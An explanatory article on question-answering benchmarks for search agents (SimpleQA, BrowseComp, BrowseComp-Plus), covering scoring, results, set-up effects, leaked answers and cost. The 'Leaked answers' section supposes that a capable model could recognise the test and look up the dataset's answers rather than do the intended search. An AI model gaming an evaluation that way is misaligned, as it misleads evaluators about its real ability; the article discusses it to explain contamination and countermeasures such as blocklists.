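The judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that names the right footballer along with a wrong one is incorrect, so a model can't pass by listing possibilities. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the share attempted, the F-score is

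2 × C / (1 + A).

The table gives closed-book results at release, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct-answer rate was 9 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its F-score was only 3 points lower because it declined about a third of the questions. The F-score still rewards some guessing, because one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model at GPT-4o's level therefore gains from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. If the penalty is nine times the credit for a right answer, guessing raises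 the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after removing wrong references and near-duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score in September 2025, at 55.6. Developers still use this version to test memory alone, as in *Thomson* (2026).

### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. According to Allabadi and colleagues, writers started each question from its answer, choosing a person, place or thing and then several properties that together should fit nothing else. The question lists the properties and asks what they describe. Writers also checked that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent all failed to find it.

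One question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s whose stars included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. The question names no person or programme.

An agent could start with lists of series that ran for only a season or so, which might give it 500 candidates. It could shorten the list with the clue that is easiest to look up, perhaps the birthplace in Tennessee, and then check the remaining casts for an immigrant from the Caribbean. The father's job is a poor starting point because it may appear only in an interview or an obituary, and failing to find it doesn't rule a series out. But anyone who already has the right title can check the clues by reading a few biographies.

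The television question is still multi-hop, since one page is unlikely to contain all the facts, but it has no fixed first step. On the *La La Land* question, an agent must find the company before it can look up the founder, and the wrong company leads to the wrong founder. An agent that tries a wrong candidate on the television question loses only the time it takes to reject it. The clues also let the agent check its final answer, although Song and colleagues consider them a hint for that reason.

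Extra effort is therefore especially useful on BrowseComp. An agent that checked the 500 series in random order would have a 20% chance of having found the right one after checking 100 and an 80% chance after 400. Four agents could divide the list between them. Four agents would help much less on a chain of hops if they all misread the question in the same way.

### From 50% to over 90%

When BrowseComp was released, most of the systems OpenAI tested scored below 10% and the best scored about 50%, according to Allabadi and colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points either way, so the first three are effectively tied. Steel's leaderboard lists 91.2% for Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights.

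These scores depend on the whole system as well as the model. The table shows scores for the same model in two set-ups, from Steel's leaderboard and a June comparison in R&D World (2026).

| Model | First set-up | Score (%) | Second set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | condenses earlier text | 69.0 | discards earlier text | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | one agent | 74.9 | several agents | 78.4 |
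| Claude Opus 4.8 | one agent | 84.3 | several agents | 88.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | one agent | 88.0 | several agents | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | one agent | 90.4 | four agents | 92.2 |

Qwen3.5 gained almost 10 points from a change in how the program handles text that no longer fits in the model's input. Mythos 5 gained 5 points from running as several agents, which is more than the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

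The search service also affects scores. In August 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested four of them with four search providers and different search limits. Its best result was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 86.2% to 91.3%.

GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 of the 1,266 questions. Some of the missed questions probably have faulty reference answers, so the leading agents have little room left to improve on BrowseComp.

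SimpleQA is usually run on a model without search and BrowseComp on an agent with it, so comparing their scores doesn't measure the effect of extra hops. OpenAI's September table has neither a SimpleQA score nor a closed-book BrowseComp score. Without browsing, SimpleQA measures what a model remembers and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The 2025 score of 55.6 was far below the ceiling, though newer models may well do better.

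If a model could browse, SimpleQA would mostly test one search and some reading. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions, so a good agent should score close to 97%, which is roughly the maximum because some questions are faulty. BrowseComp without browsing would measure how many answers a model already knows. That share was low at release because the question writers excluded questions that ChatGPT could answer.

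### BrowseComp-Plus: fixing the documents

On the live web, two agents may use different search engines, and the pages change between runs. Chen and colleagues therefore built BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every agent the same documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions with their answers and had it find web pages to support each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. To add distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected pages that a Google search returned for them.

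BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question. The researchers left out the other 436 BrowseComp questions, mostly because o3 supplied no evidence, a page would not download, or the students couldn't confirm every clue.

Most of the omitted questions are probably sound. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, or about 1,158 correct answers. Even if it answered all 830 verified questions correctly, it must also have matched the reference answer on at least 328 of the other 436.

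Chen and colleagues ran each model with two search engines. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model, ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows results for eight of the models, all from 2025.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding (%) | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding |
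|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 6.0 |
| Search-R1 32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

The better search engine added between 6.5 and 21 points. Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 added 52 points with BM25 and 60 with the better engine, so the choice of model had a much larger effect over this range.

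The models differed more in finding evidence than in using it. When Chen and colleagues supplied all the evidence documents and no distractors, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, and the gap between them shrank from 25 points to 10. A perfect search engine might not help an agent quite as much as being given the documents, because the agent would still need to write the right queries.

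One search with the original question, as in plain RAG, finds very little. The top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents with Qwen3-Embedding and 1.2% with BM25. gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 13.4% at low reasoning effort, where it averaged 1.9 searches, to 34.6% at high effort, where it averaged 23.9. It also reasoned for longer at high effort, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain. Letting GPT-4.1 open documents in full added 8 points to its score.

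Search-R1 was trained to search on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where one or two searches are often enough, and it made fewer than two per question on BrowseComp-Plus. It did no better than Qwen3-32B, although the comparison is loose because Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model. Training doesn't help very small agents much either. In *CAFE* (2026), it raises a 7B model's exact-match score from 4.4% to 7.7%, a gain of about 27 questions. These low scores make BrowseComp-Plus a poor way to rank small agents, while BrowseComp is becoming too easy to rank large ones.

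Remembering facts and searching for them are different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified but scored 41 points lower than GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus when both used the same search engine.

Chen and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was in its answers and compared this with its accuracy. With the better search engine, the calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. An agent can test its answer against every clue, so a large error suggests that it didn't check or ignored what it found.

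A better search engine may not help as much on the open web. Chen and colleagues made the document collection nearly 100 times as large and retested the two weakest models. Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better engine but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, so the better engine's advantage shrank from 7 points to less than 2. Search-R1's advantage fell from 6.5 points to 3.6. The researchers correctly concluded that the larger collection didn't change which engine was better, but these results give little reason to expect the same gain on the web.

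### Leaked answers

On the live web, an agent may find a BrowseComp answer without doing the search the question is meant to require. People can post questions with their solutions, and research papers print questions as examples. Allabadi and colleagues quote the television question in full, so an agent that searches for its wording could find their paper and learn that the question comes from BrowseComp.

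A capable model might also recognize the test from the style of its questions, since people rarely try to identify a series by the job of an actor's father. It could then search for the dataset and its answers instead of the series.

Developers try to block such pages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a blocklist for BrowseComp. A blocklist can't cover pages that nobody has noticed or answers that the model saw during training.

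A few leaked answers could change the ranking of the leading agents. Each one that turns a failure into a success adds 0.08 percentage points, so 14 would account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rise from about 50% to 91.5% would require more than 500, so leaks are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

Running the same agent with and without a blocklist would measure the effect of the blocked pages, and a closed-book run would show how many answers the model remembers. Researchers could also change a clue so that the old answer becomes wrong, as Fang and colleagues did with HotpotQA, and count how often the agent still gives it. BrowseComp-Plus prevents agents from finding newly posted answers, but they can still answer from memory.

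### More than one answer

BrowseComp accepts one answer to each question, although another may fit the clues. Suppose that, of the 500 short-lived series, one in ten starred someone from Tennessee, one in ten a Caribbean immigrant, and one in twenty the child of a long-serving officer. If these were independent, the number expected to fit all three clues by coincidence would be

500 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25,

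which gives about a 22% chance that at least one other series fits. The proportions are invented, but a writer who works backwards from one series can't easily rule out all the others.

The questions' difficulty makes this harder to check. SimpleQA could have a second person answer each question independently, but BrowseComp's questions were meant to be too hard for another person to answer within ten minutes. Students working on BrowseComp-Plus confirmed that the reference answer fitted every clue, but this doesn't rule out another answer that also fits.

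### Cost and sample size

Running BrowseComp can be expensive. Steel lists a budget of 10 million tokens for Claude Opus 5 and a price of $5 per million input tokens. An agent that used the whole budget on input would cost $50 per question, or about $63,000 for the full set, though most questions probably need far less. Runs can also be slow. Salemi and colleagues noted that agents can take an hour or more on one question when they use a large model to search raw text files.

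Smaller research groups often test on a sample of the questions. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses 200 random questions because of limits on its search service. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points.

Allabadi and colleagues chose 120 questions and kept 60 for the final test. An open-source agent that made one search and read the top page answered none of the 60 correctly, and systems from Anthropic and Google also answered none. After the researchers changed the open-source agent to split questions into parts and search repeatedly, it answered 6 correctly, or 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%.

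### Missing sub-questions

BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so researchers can't calculate a composition failure rate or a sub-question failure rate. BrowseComp-Plus includes evidence documents, which let researchers measure how much of the evidence an agent found. GPT-5 retrieved 79% of these documents with the better search engine. But researchers still can't tell from this whether the agent could have answered each part of the question separately.

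A newer version comes closer to providing this. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions that other researchers divided into hops and matched to a separate collection of 553 million web documents. They kept a question only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all found support for every hop. If they also wrote each hop as a question with its own answer, an agent could attempt the hops separately, as it can with MuSiQue.
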